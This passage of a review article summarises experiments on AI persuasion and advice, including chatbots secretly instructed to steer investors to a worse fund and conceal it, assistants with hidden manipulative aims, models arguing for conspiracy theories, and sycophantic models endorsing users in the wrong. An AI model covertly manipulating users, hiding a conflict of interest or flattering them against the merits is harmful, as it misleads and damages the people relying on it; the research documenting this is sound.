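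## Chatbots instructed to steer people towards a worse choice

A company can instruct its chatbot to recommend whatever suits the company. A bank, for instance, could have its assistant promote the fund that earns the bank the highest fees. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how well this works by having a chatbot or a paid person promote one of two investment funds, which half the time was the worse one. People who followed advice to choose the worse fund ended up with less money. Among people who would have chosen correctly on their own, about 46% chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, compared with about 23% when a person did.

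### Two funds, one strictly worse

The experiment took place online in April and May 2026. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

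An investor who pays in *x* units per period ends up with

(x − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both providers, so the first two terms decide which one is better:

| | Investing 45 units | Investing 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 |
| Provider B | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |
| Better choice | A, by 3.4% | B, by 2.2% |

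Provider A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units, and provider B for anyone who invests more. This is true however the index moves, so no attitude to risk could justify the other choice. But the fees look like a trade-off, and without advice only 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

Choosing the worse provider costs someone who invests 45 units only about 4 pence over the whole experiment, and someone who invests 100 units about 6 pence, if the index grows at its average rate of 18% per period. In a real pension, a small difference in fees compounds over decades, so savers have much more reason to check a recommendation.

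### What the advisers did

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI. It received the investor's chosen amount, both sets of fees and an instruction to "subtly steer" the investor towards one provider, which the researchers picked at random. The instructions also told it never to reveal this and to answer in at most three short sentences, but gave it no arguments to use. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests. It could therefore identify the worse provider, but still promoted it when instructed to.

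Some investors talked to this chatbot under the neutral name "AI advisor". Others read that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. A third group talked to a human participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned provider. Each of these groups had 600 investors, and another 300 received no advice. The table shows the share who chose the better provider.

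| Adviser | Adviser promoted the worse provider | Adviser promoted the better provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Paid person | 48.8% | 80.1% |

To see how much harm the bad advice did, one can compare these figures with the 63.7% who chose correctly without advice. If bad advice never made anyone choose correctly by accident, the share of would-be correct choosers whom the neutral chatbot led astray is

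(63.7 − 34.4) / 63.7 ≈ 46%

The same calculation gives 45% for the bank's chatbot and 23% for the paid person. Good advice from the neutral chatbot corrected about 65% of the people who would have chosen wrongly, compared with 72% for the bank's chatbot and 45% for the person. A chatbot's persuasiveness helps or harms people depending on whether its advice is honest.

Investors also had little sense of whether they had received good or bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the advice at 3.76 on average when the bank's chatbot steered them towards the worse provider and 3.98 when it promoted the better one. Investors with a human adviser averaged 3.55.

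### Who was led astray

Provider B was the better choice for investors who put in at least 67 units, and 87.7% of them chose it when they had no advice. When the adviser promoted the worse provider, this fell to 70.5% with a human adviser and to about 48% with either chatbot. These investors scored higher on financial literacy than those who put in less, so Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased AI advice.

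But many of these investors may have been right by luck. Among those who invested less, for whom provider A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and the rest chose provider B. Most people seem to have favoured provider B whatever they had invested, perhaps because they looked for the lower percentage fee. It is easier to talk someone out of a rule of thumb than out of a calculation they have understood, so the 46% probably overstates how often a chatbot could mislead people who understand the choice.

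### The bank's chatbot against the paid person

The bank's chatbot is the fairest comparison for the human adviser, because in both cases investors knew that somebody else could profit from their choice. The neutral chatbot came with no such disclosure, so comparing it with the human would mix up the effect of a machine with the effect of a known conflict of interest.

When the adviser promoted the worse provider, the share of investors who chose correctly was 13.6 percentage points lower with the bank's chatbot than with the person (95% interval about 6 to 22). When the adviser promoted the better provider, the share was 9.9 points higher with the chatbot (about 4 to 15). The groups took part on different days and differed somewhat. For example, 54% of the investors with a human adviser came from Europe, compared with 45% of those with the bank's chatbot. Adjusting for such differences raised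 the first gap to 14.9 points and left the second unchanged.

Investors knew whether their adviser was a human or a chatbot, and the two kinds of adviser also wrote different things. The gap therefore combines the effect of the label with the effect of the content, as Greubel and colleagues acknowledge. This means it does not show that people overweight advice because it comes from a machine. The conflicts of interest also differed slightly, since the human adviser stood to gain personally, while the chatbot's recommendation benefited a bank.

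Greubel and colleagues expected disclosure of the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but found no sign of this. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the disclosure raised the share of correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +9. A moderate benefit is still possible, since a 9-point increase would undo nearly a third of the harm. The disclosure stated only that the bank might profit, not how much or from which provider, so suspicious investors did not know which way to adjust their choices.

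### Professional advisers

The human advisers were ordinary participants, many of whom would have struggled to identify the better provider themselves. Greubel and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with 200 investors and 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. When these advisers promoted the worse provider, 38.4% of investors chose correctly, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. When they promoted the better provider, 82.2% of investors chose correctly, compared with 88.6% for the chatbots.

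By the earlier calculation, the professionals misled about 40% of the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly, much closer to the chatbot's result than to the ordinary participants'. With only about 100 investors in each direction, the 3.6-point gap between professionals and chatbots has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. For harmful advice, the experiment shows a clear difference between a chatbot and an untrained person, but not between a chatbot and a professional. A bank that replaced its commission-paid advisers with a biased chatbot might not mislead a larger share of its customers, but it could reach many more of them at little cost.

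### Why the chatbot persuaded more people

Greubel and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why the chatbots were more successful than people. Investors sent about as many messages to chatbots as to people, most often just one. Both kinds of adviser usually made a clear recommendation and based their arguments on fees, though chatbots mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for people). Neither the types of argument nor standard measures of language, such as how analytical or confident it sounded, explained the difference in success.

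The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and people 4.73. In the conversations with enough text to analyse, chatbots succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often than people. The gap shrank to 2.2 points when the researchers adjusted for the persuasiveness score, and was 6.3 points when they also adjusted for the language measures.

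This is weak evidence about the cause. GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice, and it may give higher scores to its own style of writing. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which reduces this concern, but LLMs may be biased towards the same styles. A high score also doesn't identify what made a conversation persuasive. The analysis suggests that the words mattered, but it cannot rule out that some investors trusted an AI more.

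### Wrong answers from paid persuaders

An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the content effect. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a human who earned money for changing their answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

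The researchers told quiz takers only that their partner might be a person or an AI. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. By the same calculation as for the funds, Claude turned about 22% of would-be correct answers into wrong ones and the paid person about 11%, so the model was again roughly twice as harmful as an untrained person. When Claude promoted a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a person promoted it, a gap of 10 points (95% interval 6 to 15). When the promoted answer was right, the gap was 3.5 points.

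Quiz takers weren't told whether their persuader was a human or an AI, so most of this gap probably comes from what the persuaders wrote. But Claude averaged 70 words per question and the humans 14, so many quiz takers may have guessed that they were talking to an AI and reacted to that belief.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Rejecting a person's false claim made almost no difference to how often they followed that person afterwards. This matches Jones and colleagues' finding that errors damage an LLM's influence more than a human's. People in the Bayreuth experiment had only a single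 conversation about a fund, so they had no chance to learn from earlier errors in this way.

The two experiments gave conflicting evidence about why the LLM was more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude more often used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and that this statistically explained about a fifth of its lead. In the Bayreuth transcripts, the human advisers scored higher than the chatbots on a measure of confident language. The experiments used different measures and models, so confidence may matter for some chatbots but not others.

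A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had no human persuaders of its own, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the types of question used in both. DeepSeek was more persuasive than people when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but not significantly so for right ones. This result is in the same direction as the first experiment's, though the comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

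### Are LLMs generally more persuasive than people?

These results seem to conflict with Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. LLMs were more persuasive than humans by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.08, so if the average is representative, any general advantage is tiny.

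However, the average covers very different situations, and about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Many of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single short message about a policy or vaccination, and most measured attitudes. Only one of the 12 measured behaviour. It came from the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the gap for wrong answers was about 0.35 standard deviations. The pooled result is therefore a reason to doubt that LLMs win every argument, but it is weak evidence on whether they can steer people's choices in a live conversation.

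Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the model, the subject or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation between studies. None had a significant effect alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation, but with so many factors and only 12 results, a good fit could easily arise by chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so it missed more recent comparisons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which LLMs outperformed paid persuaders and political consultants.

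### Assistants with a hidden aim

Several other experiments have tested chatbots with hidden aims, but without a human adviser for comparison.

In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or handling an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but ongoing subscription fees. For the emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

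One assistant tried to help. Another secretly tried to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden aim | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 60% | 42% |

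The alternative figures appear because the paper's abstract and results section disagree. Either way, the hidden aim had a large effect, and the list of tactics added nothing to these rates. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm. But even the assistant without the list was told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality weaknesses, and a points system rewarded it for success, so the study didn't test a hidden aim by itself. The Bayreuth chatbot, which had much simpler instructions, is better evidence that a hidden aim is enough.

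Few participants detected the assistants' hidden motives. For purchases, 13% of those with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of one, although the researchers had not asked about this. At least three quarters of participants in every group found their assistant helpful. However, everyone was choosing for an imaginary person and risked nothing, and the experiment measured how they rated the options, not what they would buy or do. People spending their own money might examine a product with almost no reviews more closely.

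Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured both belief and behaviour on a much larger scale. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky fund, or a choice between two food supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments compare a slanted chatbot with slanted text.

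The chatbot's advantage over the cards depended heavily on the subject. In finance, it changed people's preferences more than the cards did and made them more willing to stake a small bonus on their final investment plan. On public policy, it shifted beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate money. In health, neither measure of behaviour changed significantly. One version of the chatbot was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

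The poor result in health does not mean that people resist a chatbot's health advice. The cards in that experiment were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users, so the chatbot had less room to do better. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training.

Some versions of the chatbot had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the first group and 8.8% from the second, but the two groups changed beliefs and behaviour about equally in most comparisons. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful than others, although the chatbot may have made more of these appeals because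 people resisted.

This agrees with Sabour and colleagues' finding that tactics add little to a chatbot's influence. The two studies suggest that screening a chatbot's replies for emotional manipulation would miss much of its influence. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, unlike with the Bayreuth funds, neither option was clearly worse. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can steer people, but not how often people follow it to a choice that harms them.

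### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An adviser can also steer people towards a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against the theory. The researchers later checked the theories and rated 91% false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

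| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. This fits the earlier finding by Jones and colleagues that true claims are hardly more persuasive than false ones among people who are unsure. But in the first experiment, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

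GPT-4o with its standard safeguards promoted the theories almost as readily as the version without them. Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect by about two thirds, partly because the model then sometimes argued against the theory. Some effect remained because a model can mislead people with selected true facts. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people assigned to hear it argue in favour believed their theory 14 points less afterwards.

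Misleading people did not make them distrust the AI. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations that promoted a theory and by 0.37 after conversations that debunked one. People also rated the misleading arguments as stronger, but in a pooled analysis in the same paper, participants rated the debunking conversations better.

People who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade. The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a second conversation immediately afterwards corrected the false claims, and people ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. Someone misled by a chatbot in private would rarely get such a correction.

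Changes in belief did not reliably predict what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the debunking conversations. It rose by only about 9 points after Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, which was not quite statistically significant, although both models had changed beliefs a great deal. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about false claims when their reputation is at stake. The posts were a mock exercise, so the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour. Choosing a fund is private and carries no such reputational risk, so this kind of caution would give investors little protection.

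## Advice on moral dilemmas and personal conflicts

Many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to report a colleague or who was in the wrong in a quarrel, have no answer that can be looked up. People say they would rather ask a human these questions, but a machine's advice changes their judgement nearly as much as a person's does. Chatbots also take the user's side much more often than people do.

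### What people say they want

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4 also answered each letter, using one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. The researchers split 642 people into three groups. Each person considered five of the dilemmas and imagined having sent the letters.

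| What participants saw | What they chose | Choices in favour of the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

The last two groups read the same texts and answered the same question, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Naming the sources moved about 7% of choices from GPT-4 to Appiah, more than chance would easily explain.

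The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret. Reading GPT-4's answers may have reassured people, but, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, the question also changed. The first group chose a source, while the second judged two texts. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to hear from a person. The 46.3% does not measure aversion to machines, because those participants did not know which answer came from GPT-4.

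In four of the dilemmas, however, people chose the AI less often after reading its answer. These were less emotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had given clear instructions on them, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

Nobody in this experiment had to act on the advice, and both sets of answers were good. In a pilot study with 187 people, including academics and clergy who specialise in ethics, participants who did not know the sources found the two sets about equally useful. The results therefore show that people preferred human advisers, but not that they would resist bad advice from a machine.

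### Opposite answers to the same dilemma

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) examined whether ChatGPT's moral advice changes people's minds. In December 2022 they asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

The researchers showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that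 the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeated the bridge version in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and removed the supporting arguments for some participants. The table shows how many people thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment | Stated adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
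|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023 | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2025, with arguments | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2025, with arguments | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2025, without arguments | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| 2025, without arguments | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Advice from either a machine or a person could reverse the majority's judgement, and Krügel and colleagues conclude that the source makes almost no difference. In their 2023 study, the gap between the two advisers fell just short of statistical significance in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054), and there was no sign of a gap in the switch dilemma.

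However, all three comparisons in the table point towards a discount for ChatGPT. In the pooled 2025 results, the shift was about 10 points smaller with the ChatGPT label (95% interval roughly 0 to 19). A modest discount therefore seems more likely than none, at least for this dilemma. Even if the gap were 19 points, ChatGPT would have about two-thirds of the moral adviser's influence. Some of the gap may reflect perceived expertise, since "moral advisor" suggests someone qualified to judge such matters.

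The 2023 analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This ensures that they had noticed the label, but people who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it and be excluded. If so, the figures overstate how much advice influences an ordinary reader.

Most participants did not think the advice had affected them. In the 2023 experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it, though they thought this was true of only 67% of the others. Krügel and colleagues used these answers to work out what participants believed they would have decided alone. If people had recognised the influence, these imagined judgements would have been the same regardless of the advice. But people who had read advice to sacrifice one person were more likely to say they would have favoured the sacrifice anyway. Only those who had read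 the moral adviser's advice about the bridge recognised part of the effect. Those who had read ChatGPT's advice showed no sign of recognising any of it, so they had no reason to correct for it.

The supporting arguments made no significant difference to people's judgements. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of an unpleasant choice, and that people justify following it afterwards. They cite as evidence that, among people who followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who got the same text from the moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6 when the advice included arguments). But this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. People who doubt chatbots may have followed ChatGPT only when they found its advice convincing, which would produce the same pattern.

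*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, hardly changed with either source's advice.

Philosophers disagree about the trolley problem, so neither answer is plainly harmful advice. The worry is that people adopted whichever answer they received. By 2025, ChatGPT no longer recommended either answer to this problem, but it may not detect a less famous dilemma within an everyday question.

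### Advice modelled on criminals

In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested whether an adviser's bad reputation makes people more careful, as it should. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter had to hire one of the two and thought the stranger more suitable. The others concerned a place on a kidney waiting list and a police raid on one of two suspicious firms. An adviser told participants, at random, that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Advice that it was acceptable was arguably unethical towards the stranger.

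| Adviser | Favoured the friend after "unacceptable" | Favoured the friend after "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |

The human's advice had the largest effect, but the differences between advisers were not significant. The effect of the unexplained algorithm was just short of significance on this measure but clear on a finer one, a scale from 0 to 100 of how strongly people leaned towards the stranger.

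In the final experiment, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals' judgements. The algorithm's advice influenced people's decisions, but the criminal's did not. This suggests that people may overweight unethical advice when a machine passes it on, perhaps because they see the machine as neutral and forget whose judgements it copies.

The finding needs a replication. It rests on a significant effect for one adviser and none for the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. Krügel and colleagues also point out that a criminal may know what is right, so ignoring a criminal's advice isn't obviously wise. Like the trolley experiments, this one measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation.

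### Chatbots that take the user's side

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the advice took. A real chatbot receives only the user's version of a quarrel, and its answer may depend on what the user seems to want. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the merits.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault.

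| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful conduct | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the first two rows by saying that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 87% in the table depends on that interpretation.

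The harmful statements included plans to lie about when documents had been sent and to copy a former supervisor's signature onto new work. The models often expressed approval in measured language. In one example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

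Two features of the method exaggerate the contrast. People endorsed none of the Reddit posters because the researchers selected posts on that basis, although Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other human baselines. The rates for general advice and harmful conduct count only replies that took a clear position. A typical model took one on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, which implies that it clearly endorsed the conduct in only about a tenth of all its replies. The models are also at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently.

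### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not to.

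The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

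Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologising, taking the initiative to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In these, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Writing a letter is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody sent the letters as part of a real dispute.

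The effects were smaller in the live conversations, where people already had their own memories and opinions of the conflict. That experiment is more realistic but leaves more doubt about whether the advice was harmful. The Reddit community had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had heard the other side of the participants' own quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

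None of the experiments had a group that received neutral advice or no advice. The researchers found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without such a group, it is unclear how much of each difference came from affirmation making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. If criticism caused most of the difference, a sycophantic chatbot leaves people's attitudes roughly unchanged but deprives them of a useful correction.

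### Trusted less, but just as influential

In the experiment with 801 people, everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written them. This isolated the effect of the label.

Participants thought better of the adviser when it was labelled human. On seven-point scales, they rated its reply 0.64 points higher for quality and the adviser 1.09 points higher for moral trustworthiness, and they were more willing to return for advice. But the label did not significantly affect how far they thought they were in the right, how willing they were to make amends, or how much the affirming replies influenced them. The widths of the reported intervals suggest that the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point in that influence, roughly a third of the affirming replies' effect on how far participants felt in the right.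 People may therefore have discounted the machine's advice modestly, as in the trolley experiments, but much less than they distrusted the machine.

This is the best evidence here of a gap between stated preference and behaviour, because the same people gave both sets of answers. It conflicts with the meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association, in which people resisted AI advice more when they had to decide whether to follow it than when they only judged it. The different outcomes studied may explain the conflict. People choose deliberately whether to adopt a health plan, so they can refuse one because it comes from a machine. But they can come away from a conversation feeling blameless without having chosen to follow an adviser, and may think they reached that view alone.

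A preference for human advice also matters only when people can get it. Participants in the first group of Meincke and colleagues' experiment chose a human expert nearly three quarters of the time, but few people have a professional ethicist to consult about a quarrel, while a chatbot is always available.

### Following personal advice for weeks

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied how people used AI advice in their own lives. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

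Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice.

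Luettgau and colleagues had an LLM grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. More than 60% of people said they had followed even high-stakes advice. People with problems of intermediate severity were the most likely to report following the advice, but 62% of those with the most severe problems also did. They conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to the stakes. This is slightly too strong, because the estimate leaned towards less following at higher stakes and its 95% interval only just included zero. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, so few people received advice that could change their lives.

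The researchers found no lasting benefit from the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but so did people in the control group who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely to act and more likely to feel better.

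The trial did not test harmful advice, because a filter replaced replies it classified as harmful before anyone saw them. The researchers estimate that without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply. The filter was trained on ratings from professionals, who often disagreed about what was harmful, so some bad advice may have got through. The filter would be especially likely to miss a tactful reply that takes the wrong side in a family argument.

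The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so a friend or counsellor might have achieved more or less than 75.6%. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated to please the researchers. The control group probably would have done the same, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole 16-point difference. But some of the difference may arise because people with a problem have more reason to act than people with a hobby.

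A chatbot's overall sycophancy did not significantly predict whether people followed its advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. Since users shape these conversations, people already inclined to follow advice may also have drawn more flattery from the chatbot.

### Why agreement may escape the discount

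People usually have the chance to discount advice when it conflicts with what they already think. The conflict prompts them to ask which view is right, and they can take into account who the adviser is. Advice that agrees with them does not prompt this question. The weight of advice also cannot measure the effect of advice that matches a person's first answer. For example, if someone suspects that a quarrel was not their fault and advice makes them sure of it, their answer has not changed, but they are less likely to apologise.

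Advice that agrees with people also suits them, and the die-rolling experiments suggested that people follow advice when it suits them. Someone who is told they were right is spared an awkward apology, so they have little reason to look for faults in the advice or its source.

People lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm when they see it make a mistake, but errors of this kind can improve an adviser's reputation. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and in the live conversations they trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A user who judges a chatbot by how its advice feels will therefore learn to trust a sycophantic one. The other party to the quarrel is best placed to point out the mistake but isn't in the conversation. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention that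 person or consider their point of view, an omission that is harder to notice than a false statement.

Users may also mistake agreement for a neutral verdict. People know that friends tend to take their side and can allow for it, but a machine has no obvious reason to do so. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to Stanford University they rated affirming and critical chatbots as equally objective. In the experiment that varied the label, affirmation had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. However, people may call an adviser objective because it has convinced them. If a machine's apparent neutrality made its agreement more persuasive, the AI label should have increased the adviser's influence, but there was no measurable increase. Lower trust in the machine may have cancelled out the advantage, but the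 experiment cannot show whether it did.

If the label makes little difference, the harm depends mainly on how often each adviser agrees with someone who is in the wrong. Suppose a chatbot does so 51% of the time, as with the Reddit posts, and a frank acquaintance 20% of the time. If each affirmation lowers willingness to make amends by 0.49 points, as in the live conversations, people who consult the chatbot will on average be

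0.49 × (0.51 − 0.20) ≈ 0.15

points less willing than those who consult the acquaintance. But a devoted friend who takes their side 70% of the time would do more damage than the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with crowdsourced answers from strangers, who owe the person nothing. How chatbots compare with the friends and relatives whom people would otherwise ask remains untested in these experiments.

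## What assistant designers can do, and what has been tested

If a chatbot tends to side with users who are in the wrong, its designers can warn users about this, make them think before they read its answer, or train the chatbot to disagree more often. Labels and warnings have had clearer effects on what people think of a chatbot than on how much it influences them. Steps that slow people down reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but often on right advice too. Changing the advice has had the largest effects.

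### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

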